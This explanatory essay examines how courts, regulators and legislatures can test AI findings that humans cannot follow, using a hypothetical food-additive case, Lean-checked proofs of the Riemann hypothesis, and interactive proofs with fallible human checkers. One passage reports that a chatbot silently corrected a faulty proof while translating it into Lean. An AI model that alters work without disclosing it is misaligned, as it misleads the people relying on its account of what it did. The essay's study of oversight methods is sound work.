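# How courts, regulators and legislatures can contest AI findings that no human expert can check

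## What does it mean to contest a finding that no human can check?

Public bodies often rely on experts when they make decisions. A court might hear from a toxicologist, or a food regulator might commission a laboratory. The judge may not understand the chemistry, but the judge and the parties can question the toxicologist, who does. AI systems have begun to weaken this arrangement by producing results in mathematics and the sciences faster than people can examine them, including some that hold for reasons nobody can explain. Courts, regulators and legislatures still have to decide whether to act on these results.

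A *finding* here is a factual claim that an AI system produces and that someone offers to an institution as a reason for a decision. To *contest* a finding is to put it through a procedure that could lead the institution to reject it, limit it or give it less weight. The party relying on the finding is its *proponent*, and the party disputing it is the *opponent*. An opponent can succeed without refuting the finding, and it may be enough to show, for example, that the finding holds only at high doses.

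In a hypothetical case, an AI system reports that a food additive that has been on sale for years harms people who eat it. The manufacturer disputes the finding. A consumer is suing the manufacturer, a food regulator has opened a file, and some legislators want a ban. The system reached its answer by combining thousands of measurements in a way that no toxicologist can follow.

### Secrecy, cost and reasoning beyond any human

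There are three quite different reasons why nobody may have checked such a finding, and people often run them together.

Experts may be unable to check a finding because the method behind it is secret. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes research on how trade-secret claims limit the testing of forensic software, including in criminal cases. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), an analysis of disputes over deployed systems, found that organisations often use opacity deliberately to impede scrutiny and protect commercial interests. Toxicologists could check the additive finding if the developer gave them access to the method.

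Checking a finding may also take too much time or money. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes an inequality in which the number of items needing review, multiplied by the reviewer time each one takes, must not exceed the reviewer time available. An office with 10,000 reviewer hours a year and files that take 20 hours each can properly review 500 of them. When more arrive, it must skip some or review them all less carefully. Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but there are signs of the pressure it describes. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito calculates that if an office doubled its capacity while its load grew by 30% a year, the load would catch up in 2.6 years. Computing power and data are also easier for some parties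 to get than for others, so the additive's manufacturer might pay to rerun the whole analysis when the consumer who is suing probably could not afford to.

The remaining possibility is that no human could follow the reasoning, however open the developer and however large the budget. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts that in 2004 he called computer simulations "epistemically opaque" because they involve more relevant steps than a person can follow. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses a stricter definition from 2011, under which a process is *essentially* opaque to a particular knower at a particular time if that knower, given its nature, cannot know all the relevant elements. Because this definition is relative to a knower and a time, another machine,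 or a toxicologist with better tools in ten years, might be able to follow a process that no toxicologist can follow today.

A finding can be checkable even when the system that produced it is opaque. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes every system built on neural networks, including large language models, as opaque both in practice and in principle. Yet if such a system picks out a forged invoice from a million genuine ones, an accountant can still look at the invoice. Checking becomes a problem when people cannot examine the support for the conclusion. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) illustrates this distinction with chess engines, which play at a level no human can match. AI-made theories might likewise predict experiments very accurately while scientists could not argue about them, extend them or tell when they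 fail. For an institution that has to act, being unable to tell when a theory fails is the most worrying of these limits.

Courts have always relied on experts whose findings judges and juries cannot check themselves, but another expert can go through the reasoning and say where it fails. Saks (2023) describes the "expert dilemma", which the American judge Learned Hand made famous, in which a court calls experts because it lacks their knowledge and for the same reason cannot tell which of two conflicting experts is right. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that relying on a human expert is acceptable because the understanding exists in a person whom others can question and hold to account. When no human understands an AI system's output, there is no such person. They also consider the opposing view, that established reliability is enough,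 and allow that it may suffice for knowledge, though not for understanding. That concession helps courts, which mainly need the right answer, but they still lose the most familiar way of finding out when the answer is wrong.

The obstacles to checking a finding that law has dealt with are mostly secrecy and cost. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes opacity caused by trade secrets from opacity caused by complexity and calls them "different in law but similar in effect". The effect is similar for the person subject to the finding, but the remedies have little in common. A judge can order a company to disclose its method, and a legislature can pay for more reviewers, but neither can enable people to follow reasoning that is beyond human understanding.

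Recent American rule-making follows this pattern. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts, has been drafting Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. In its draft note, the committee tells judges to consider, among other things, what records the system keeps, whether independent evaluators have access to it and how much information the opponent has received. These are mostly questions about access. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), thinks the existing rules are largely adequate, but that no rule squarely stops a non-expert, such as a police officer, from testifying that a chatbot named the culprit. That problem concerns who presents the output in court, and it would arise even if the output were easy to check.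 Rule 707 is not in force. The committee declined in May 2026 to move it forward without more study, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Checking the claim and checking the source

The draft note does contain one paragraph on the hard case. Sometimes, the committee writes, "nobody is able to explain" how a system reached a result, and then a court should in most cases hold that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this by calling an expert to show how the machine was trained and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low rate of error. (*Validation* means measuring a system's error rate on cases whose right answers are known.)

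In the additive case, such a study would check the source of the finding by testing the system's conclusions about other additives. If those were usually right, the court would infer that the system is probably right this time. To check the claim itself, someone would have to test this additive, for example by feeding it to animals.

People can check a claim without following the reasoning behind it. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and still use lithium without one. Clinical trials can show that a treatment works without explaining how. Heidari and Mohseni call such a result *verified* but not *understood*, and they want scientific papers to label it that way. Most public decisions require only that a result be verified.

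A check on the source is weaker in one respect, because it gives the same figure to every output of the same type and so cannot identify the false one. If a manufacturer objects that the system is usually right about additives but wrong about the one it makes, a validation study cannot settle the objection unless it included very similar additives. Both kinds of check also need some basis outside the system. Heidari and Mohseni argue that confirming an AI system remains accurate in a new domain requires a test that does not rest wholly on the system itself.

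### Four kinds of finding

How much checking is possible depends on what comes with a finding, or after it.

Some findings come with a *certificate*, extra material that lets a checker weaker than the AI confirm the claim. The clearest example is a mathematical proof that an ordinary computer program can verify line by line. When a finding has a certificate, an institution can check the claim directly, so its source matters little.

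Other findings are claims that later events will settle. If a system predicts that a dam will fail within five years, everyone will know by then whether it was right, but that may be after the decision has been made and sometimes after the damage is done. Checking predictions against events is more practical when a system makes many short-range ones, because it soon has a record of how often it was right.

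Some findings, like the one about the additive, have neither a certificate nor a date on which the truth comes out, but they resemble cases with known answers. Toxicologists have settled the effects of many other additives, so researchers can run the system on those and count its mistakes. This checks the source of the finding, and the result applies to the new additive only to the extent that it resembles the others. The committee includes a version of this condition in its draft note, which says judges should consider whether the process has been validated in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand.

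Some findings have none of these supports. Suppose a system reports that a merger twelve years ago raised prices by 4%. Nobody will ever observe what prices would have been without the merger. There may be no comparable mergers with an agreed answer, and the system provides no certificate. If no human can follow the reasoning either, an opponent has very little basis for contesting the finding.

A finding can move from one group to another. If an additive has a chemical structure unlike anything in the test set, the finding about it no longer belongs with those that resemble known cases, and may have no support at all. A regulator that orders a long-term feeding study moves the finding the other way, because the results will help to settle the question.

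### What the report is worth in numbers

Suppose the system did well in the validation study, reporting "harmful" for 90% of the harmful additives and 5% of the harmless ones. A "harmful" report is then 18 times as likely for a harmful additive as for a harmless one (90 ÷ 5). This number is the report's *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

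How likely the finding is to be true depends on how common harmful additives are as well as on the ratio, so a ratio of 18 does not by itself make the finding 18 times as likely to be true as false. If 10% of such additives are harmful, the system's reports on 1,000 of them would be as follows.

| | Reported harmful | Reported harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
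| Actually harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 additives that the system reports as harmful, 90 are harmful, or about 67%. The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the report, the odds of harm are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is the same 67%. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, provided its ratio accounts for any overlap with the earlier evidence.

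An opponent can challenge several parts of this calculation. If only 1% of such additives are harmful, the same report raises the probability of harm to just 15%. If the validation study was flawed and the true false-alarm rate is 20%, the ratio drops from 18 to 4.5 and the probability from 67% to 33%. The opponent can also bring new evidence about this additive without challenging the system. An animal study whose result is four times as likely if the additive is harmless as if it is harmful would also lower the probability from 67% to 33%.

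The value of any procedure for contesting the finding therefore depends on how far it can move the 67%, and whether it moves it towards the truth. A hearing that would come out the same way whether or not the additive is harmful has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the 67% unchanged, however thorough it looks.

Rejecting a true finding is also a mistake. An institution that threw out all 135 reports would keep 45 harmless additives on sale, but also 90 harmful ones. Suppose instead that a procedure rejects 60% of the false reports and 20% of the true ones. Then 18 false and 72 true reports survive, and a surviving report is right 80% of the time, but 18 harmful additives stay in food. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Scrutiny that is merely hostile or slow can reject true and false reports at the same rate. If it rejects 60% of both, 36 true and 18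 false reports survive, and a surviving report is right 67% of the time, the same as before. The institution has then discarded 54 correct warnings without making the remaining reports more trustworthy.

All of these calculations depend on the 90% and 5% rates. Nobody has measured such rates for findings that resemble no solved case, so the institution does not know whether the likelihood ratio is high or low.

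### A court, a regulator and a legislature

The same 67% means different things to the bodies that receive it.

A court decides one past case on the evidence that the parties bring, and it usually cannot wait ten years to see whether more people fall ill. It also faces a narrower question than the one the system answered. The consumer must show that the additive caused their own illness, and a harmful additive does not harm everyone who eats it. In an ordinary civil case, the test is whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a small change in a probability near 50% can decide the case.

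A regulator has more options. It can order the manufacturer to run tests, restrict the additive in the meantime and revisit the decision when results arrive. American courts allow an agency to reverse a decision if it can justify the change. In *Ass'n of Pub.-Saf. Commc'ns Officials-Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1996), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Federal Communications Commission's withdrawal of an exemption that had spared public-safety organisations from having to give up their radio frequencies, because the commission had given reasons and had evidence in the record to support them. A regulator may struggle to meet that condition if its best evidence is a conclusion that nobody can explain.

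Legislators vote without any standard of proof. A member may support a ban on the additive at 67%, at 15%, or because of letters from constituents. U.S. courts do little to test the facts afterwards. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a distinction that Congress had drawn between two types of cable system, although the commission had told a lower court that it knew of no justification beyond what one of the judges had already suggested. The Supreme Court held that a legislative classification in social and economic policy stands if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could support it, even if the assumptions behind it are wrong. The exceptions are classifications that infringe fundamental rights or single out groups that the constitution specially protects. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the outcome, objected that such review was "tantamount to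 no review at all". If Congress banned the additive because of a false finding, the manufacturer could probably not overturn the ban under this test by proving the finding false. It would have to make its case before the vote or persuade Congress to change the law.

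## Which AI findings can be checked without being understood?

A person can sometimes confirm an answer that they could never have found. For example, showing by hand that 8,051 is not a prime number means trying one divisor after another, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can multiply them and confirm it in a minute. For a suitably chosen 600-digit number, no published method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, yet it can multiply them in a fraction of a second. The factors are a certificate, which means that anyone can check them without trusting the person or system that supplied them, because a wrong pair gives the wrong product.

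Often only one answer to a yes-or-no question has a certificate. Suppose a court must decide whether a state could have drawn voting districts of equal population without splitting any town. If an AI system finds such a map, the map is the certificate, and a clerk can add up the populations. If the system reports that no such map exists, it may have nothing comparable to offer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a more abstract example, in which producing values that satisfy a set of logical conditions is enough to show that the conditions can all hold together. Nobody knows of a short certificate that always works for showing that they cannot.

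### Checking by asking questions

Some claims become checkable when the checker can ask questions. For example, a colour-blind person might hold two balls that look identical to them, while a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person can test the claim by putting the balls behind their back, tossing a coin to decide whether to swap them, bringing them out again and asking the friend, "Did I swap them?"

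If the balls differ in colour, the friend can answer correctly every time, but if they are identical, the friend can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is one in 1,048,576. Passing every round is therefore about a million times more likely if the balls differ than if they are identical, which is a likelihood ratio of about a million. Someone who first thought the claim 1% likely should now be more than 99.9% sure of it, even though they still can't see the difference.

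Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an *interactive proof*. The test works only if the coin toss stays secret, because a friend who saw it could pass every round with identical balls. Twenty correct answers show only that the friend can tell the balls apart. If both balls are red and one has a scratch, the friend can pass by looking for the scratch, so the checker needs some other reason to believe that the balls differ in colour.

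### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A striking real case of checking without understanding is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI system, Claude, consisted of about 17 million lines of computer code with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Experts had certified the proof as correct by 21 November, too soon for anyone to have read that much.

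They could do so because the code was in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step must follow from earlier steps, established results or a few *axioms*, which Lean's users accept without proof. Lean's *kernel* enforces this. Breitner (2026) describes it in *Riemann con leche* as a small trusted component that every proof has to pass. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so someone who trusts it does not have to trust Claude or Alpöge.

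*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof. It answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly the vetted statement, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. These programs worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

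Mathematicians outside the company also published their own checks. Sutherland (2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) both found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't cheat by adding an axiom that implies the conclusion, which would be easy to do. Rubinstein also checked all 175,187 files with the kernel and ran a second, independently written checker on everything the theorems depend on, with no errors.

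On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same theorems, word for word. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels in the test accepted it after a five-hour run.

A shorter proof helps an opponent who has to pay to check it. Buzzard recalls in the Xena post that Anthropic once asked him to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company gave him access to a 96-core machine. A court might reasonably hesitate to rely on a check that the opponent could run only on the proponent's equipment.

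The checkers can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, and Lean's kernel accepted it even though it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and that a separate bug let it past a week-old version of the main independent checker, which was written by different people. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

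Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one with a proof that it can accept only consistent mathematics, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A fault in the software that builds or runs the checker could still cause a mistake, so the developers translated it into a second programming language, where the same fault is unlikely to recur. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. The remaining risk of error is far smaller than in a long proof that only humans have read.

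### What people still had to judge

No program can establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that a person has to read that statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* identifies two files, out of 175,187, that contain the whole claim, so there is little to read.

Even short statements can mislead. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous. If the statement covered only the case n = 3, for example, a proof that eighteenth-century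 mathematicians could have supplied would pass every automatic check.

This risk was low for the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge did not choose the wording of the formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported one in Mathlib. The release also proved a more general hypothesis, using its own formal wording. Artificial Wasteland shows that in two of those statements, replacing "greater than" with "at least" would allow counterexamples. A court or regulator could reduce this risk by having a neutral expert write the formal statement before the proponent produces a proof.

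This is harder when the statement is long. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. According to Xena, the definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked a central part of them carefully. OpenAI also released 290 AI-produced theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases, according to the same post, the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

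A written proof can also be faulty even when its formal version is valid. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that got the factors wrong, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. They found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One written estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they argue that it does not show the written argument to be correct.

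The difference matters whenever a public body relies on more than the final theorem. Suppose an engineer uses an intermediate formula from the written paper to set a safety limit for a pipeline. The certificate covers that formula only if someone has confirmed that the same formula appears in the Lean code.

### When the checker is a person

Unlike Lean's kernel, a regulator's employee questioning an AI system might get tired partway through or misread an answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) examines how interactive proofs change when the checker is a fallible human and the claimant is a large language model.

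The analysis bounds two kinds of error in each round. A check that the person carries out correctly has at most a probability *q* of passing a false claim. The person carries out the check correctly with probability at least *c*, so the chance of human error is at most 1 − *c*. A false claim is certain to fail only if the person does the check correctly and the check exposes the falsehood, so its chance of surviving a round is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

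With the coloured balls, *q* is ½. If the colour-blind person handles 90% of rounds correctly, a false claim has at most a 55% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) of surviving each round. The table shows the effect over several rounds, assuming the friend always answers as well as possible and the claim is rejected after a single wrong answer.

| Rounds | Rounds handled correctly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
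|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.0006% | 12% |
| 5 | 99% | 3.3% | 95% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.0001% | 82% |

Over 20 rounds, human error does little to help a false claim pass, but it can make rejection of a true one very likely. Longer questioning is therefore not always better, because each round is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit on false acceptance holds however cleverly the claimant adapts its answers, provided the two bounds are right. The guarantee for true claims also requires the AI system to give adequate answers, and it could fail to do so in any round.

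The design of a check matters at least as much as the care of the checker. In one example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks just one requirement, checking a requirement at random has a 1% chance of picking the broken one. An organiser who is right 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, and would almost certainly make a mistake before then. Checking all 100 requirements once would make more sense.

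A person can check the product of two 20-by-20 grids of numbers without repeating the whole multiplication. Repeating it is exact in principle, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person would do it correctly only 94% of the time, which leaves up to a 6% risk of accepting a wrong answer. A method published by Rusins Freivalds in 1977 multiplies the grids by a random column of zeros and ones. Each test has at least a 50% chance of revealing an error in the product, even if only one entry is wrong. Five tests reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer to about 3%, while accepting a correct product at least 91% of the time. Nobody has yet measured the human reliability that these figures assume.

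Ordinary questioning has no such bounds. In the same paper's simulations, one language model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer. On very hard exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated model, accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers and 25% of the right ones unchanged, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning a different model, accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones. It was about twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, which is the same likelihood ratio the colour-blind person gets from a single round with the balls.

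### The additive finding

The report about the food additive cannot be certified the way the Riemann proof can, because it rests on measurements and judgments. Lean could confirm that a conclusion follows from 4,000 recorded measurements, but not that a technician read the instrument correctly. Lechner and colleagues suggest that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from learning facts about the universe that people have not. If so, many important findings will be like the additive report. Certificates help a weak checker verify a claim it could not have computed, but they help much less when the claim depends on what the system has learned from experience.

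Part of the finding may still be checkable. Mathematicians trying to understand the Riemann proof have been separating its deductions from its premises. Rubinstein's draft 265-page guide reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses, which it does not prove. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) maps the closing deductions, which Lean has also checked separately, with the hardest estimate left as an explicit assumption. Each of these shows that the conclusion follows if the premises hold. The complete Lean proof also establishes the premises.

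For the additive, the regulator could ask the proponent for an argument in the same form. It might conclude that the additive raises the risk of liver disease in people who eat it regularly, given these premises:

- The recorded measurements are accurate.
- Human livers respond to the additive in much the same way as rat livers.
- People who eat a lot of it do not differ in some other way that explains their illnesses.
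- Regular consumers eat at least 20 milligrams a day.
- The liver changes in the data lead to disease.

A computer could check that the conclusion follows from the premises, which would rule out errors in logic and arithmetic. The opponent could then focus on the premises, and a toxicologist can dispute any of them without understanding how the AI system works.

A valid deduction can still leave doubt about its conclusion. If the five premises are independent and each is 90% likely, the probability that all of them are true is 59%. The conclusion is then at least 59% likely, since it could also be true for other reasons. If an opponent persuades a judge that the premise about rats is only 70% likely, that minimum falls to 46%. The argument alone would then no longer show that harm is more likely than not, though this would not prove the additive safe.

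Some premises also allow random checks. If 1% of the 4,000 measurements are wrong, repeating 300 chosen at random has about a 96% chance of catching at least one error. If the conclusion depends on a single wrong measurement, the same check has only a 7.5% chance of finding it. Comparing the figures with the laboratory's notebooks would take less work, but it would miss a badly calibrated instrument. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that confirming that a source contains a statement does not show that the statement is correct.

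A formal statement is more likely to differ from the intended claim in regulation than in mathematics. A "harmful" product could be one that changes a blood test result, causes a diagnosed disease or shortens life, and an AI system could prove its claim under one definition while the law uses another. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but regulators and manufacturers may still be arguing about what counts as harm when a system produces its finding.

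Splitting the finding helps least when the system cannot state its reasons as premises that people can assess. Suppose it compared the additive with thousands of other chemicals and found a pattern that no toxicologist can describe. The proponent could write a formally valid argument with the premise "chemicals that fit this pattern damage the human liver". Lean would accept the deduction, but almost all of the dispute would be about whether that premise is true. The opponent would do better to ask how often the pattern correctly predicts the effects of chemicals whose effects on people are known.

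## What can human experts test when they cannot follow the reasoning?

An expert who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning can still look for bad inputs, use outside the tested range, undisclosed choices and conflicts of interest. A toxicologist working for the additive's manufacturer might find that one laboratory recorded doses in micrograms while the others used milligrams, or that the additive differs so much from those in the validation study that the measured error rates do not apply to it. She might also find that the developer left out a group of studies without saying so, or owns shares in a competitor.

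The system can also be wrong when the data are sound, the additive is ordinary and the developer is candid, and then this kind of scrutiny will find nothing. Suppose that a third of the 45 false "harmful" reports in the earlier example come from defects an expert could find, that experts find 80% of those, and that they mistakenly object to 10% of the 90 true reports. They will object to 12 false reports and 9 true ones. The reports they don't object to are right 71% of the time, only slightly better than the original 67%. Only 43% of the reports they do object to are right, which is too low to meet the standard of proof in an ordinary civil case.

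### Cross-examining a party's expert

In American courts, each side usually hires its own experts, and the other side's lawyer questions them before the judge or jury. Taff-Rice (2026) points out in *You can't cross examine a machine* that a lawyer can ask a human expert why she prioritized certain data and how confident she is, and can expose a bias or a commercial motive. Lawyers could type the same questions into a chatbot, but it is not under oath and faces no penalty for a false answer.

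They can, however, question whoever presents the finding, and some of the best questions require no knowledge of toxicology. One is how many times the developer ran the analysis. Suppose the developer tried 20 versions and submitted one that came out "harmful". If each version has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, at least one version will come out "harmful" 64% of the time when the additive is harmless, and almost certainly when it is harmful. The likelihood ratio then falls from 18 to about 1.6, and the probability of harm from 67% to 15%. The real drop would be smaller because versions of one analysis would tend to share errors, but an honest answer could still weaken the finding more than a month of studying the system would.

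The method depends on a witness who knows the answers and an opponent who has the resources to find the right questions. It also depends on the audience. *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) tested whether a second expert helps mock jurors recognise poor research. The second expert made them more sceptical of expert testimony generally, but no better at telling sound from flawed research. Scepticism that applies equally to true and false findings would not change the 67% figure.

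### Experts who work for the court, or testify together

A judge can also appoint an expert who answers to the court. Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows this, and both parties can question the expert. In the best-known example, the litigation over silicone breast implants, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996, from epidemiology, immunology, rheumatology and toxicology. About two years later they reported that the research did not show that implants caused the diseases at issue.

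A court-appointed expert works for neither party, which removes one conflict of interest. The court can also give the expert confidential data that the developer would refuse to give the manufacturer's own witness. The expert could then run the system on additives that neither party chose. A suitable expert may be hard to find, since many people who understand a system well have worked for its developer or want to.

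The larger risk is that the court-appointed expert ends up deciding the case. Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed American federal judges for *Court-Appointed Experts*, and only 2 of the 58 who answered the question reported an outcome that conflicted with the appointed expert's advice. If a court's toxicologist overlooks a gap in the data, nobody in the courtroom may be able to correct her unless the parties also bring their own experts.

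Australian courts developed a different arrangement, called *concurrent evidence* or "hot-tubbing". The opposing experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side, and the judge, the lawyers and the experts themselves can all ask questions. An expert who hears a bad answer can immediately say what is wrong with it, instead of waiting days for a lawyer to raise the point.

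Joint expert statements work well for inputs and tested ranges. If two toxicologists agree that 3,900 of the 4,000 measurements are sound, the hearing can concentrate on the other 100. Experts are less likely to raise conflicts of interest, because they tend to be more comfortable challenging a colleague's data than asking about the colleague's income. If both experts accept all the data but neither understands what the system did with them, their joint statement may contain no disagreements. A judge could easily read that as support for the finding, when it only means that neither expert found a defect.

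### The science court

In *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that governments needed a separate institution to judge disputed scientific facts. A task force he led described a procedure in 1976. Each side has a "case manager", a scientist who argues for it. The case managers list their factual claims, and each accepts or challenges the other's. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the dispute, hears evidence on the challenged claims and publishes its conclusions. The panel does not recommend policy, which Kantrowitz wanted to leave to elected officials.

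In the additive case, the proponent would have to list separate claims about the measurements, consumers' exposure and the validation study. The manufacturer might accept most of them. If it disputed the claim that the validation study included chemicals similar to the additive, the panel could settle that by comparing their structures. Written claims also make it harder to hide choices, because a case manager who lists the studies used can expect to be asked about the ones left out.

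The procedure helps less when the dispute is about the pattern itself. Kantrowitz relied on informed adversaries to find the weak step in each other's reasoning, and neither side can do that here. Nobody has held a science court in the full form the task force described. In the late 1970s Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed one for a dispute about the health effects of a power line, but the parties never agreed on terms. Critics also doubted that scientists could separate facts from values as cleanly as Kantrowitz hoped. The dispute over what "harmful" means in the additive finding illustrates that difficulty.

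### How can a novice choose between two experts?

All of these procedures eventually leave a judge, juror or official listening to experts who disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked whether a novice can ever have good grounds for believing one of them. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence the novice could use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
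- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The experts' arguments help least with an AI finding. Goldman accepts that a novice often cannot assess an expert's premises, but suggests that the novice may still notice when one expert answers every objection while the other repeats old points. An expert who relies on an AI system's conclusion can answer "why should this pattern mean liver damage?" only by pointing to the system's output. That answer looks weak even if the finding is true, so the manufacturer's expert, who can draw on conventional toxicology, may win the exchange despite being wrong.

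The number of experts who agree can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement adds no evidence, because the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Much the same is true of ten toxicologists who endorse the additive finding because they have all read the same AI output. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if five of them had run their own feeding studies.

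An expert's credentials do little to establish that an AI system is reliable. The toxicologist's doctorate shows that she understands livers, but it is little evidence that she can tell when the system is wrong. Outside evaluators could vouch for the system itself, provided that they have tested it on similar questions and someone confirms that they did.

Interests are the easiest of the five to investigate, because a novice can read a contract without knowing the science. An AI system makes this harder because more people were involved in producing it. Even if the witness is independent, the company that trained the system or the firm that supplied its data may stand to profit from the finding.

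Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A layperson who cannot follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. A track record is easier to build for an AI system than for a human expert. Anyone with access can test a system on thousands of solved cases in an afternoon, while a toxicologist may give an opinion on a few dozen additives in a career. Someone must still have established the answers to the test cases independently.

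### Pickett and Cybercheck

Experts can test very little without access to the system, and American courts have handled two disputes over access quite differently. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that analyses samples containing several people's DNA and calculates how much more likely the sample is if the suspect contributed to it than if not. The defence wanted its own experts to read the program's source code, the instructions that programmers write. The program's maker considered the code a trade secret and argued that a person reading ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years to review its roughly 170,000 lines.

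A New Jersey appeals court sided with the defence, holding that a defendant who shows a specific need can examine the source code of novel software of this kind under an order that protects the maker's secrets. It also gave the defence access to records of testing, design, bugs and changes. The court had reason to think such a review worthwhile. In an earlier federal case, a defence expert read the code of another DNA program, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, and found that it discarded some of the data in certain circumstances without notifying users. Two DNA programs have also reached different conclusions about the same sample.

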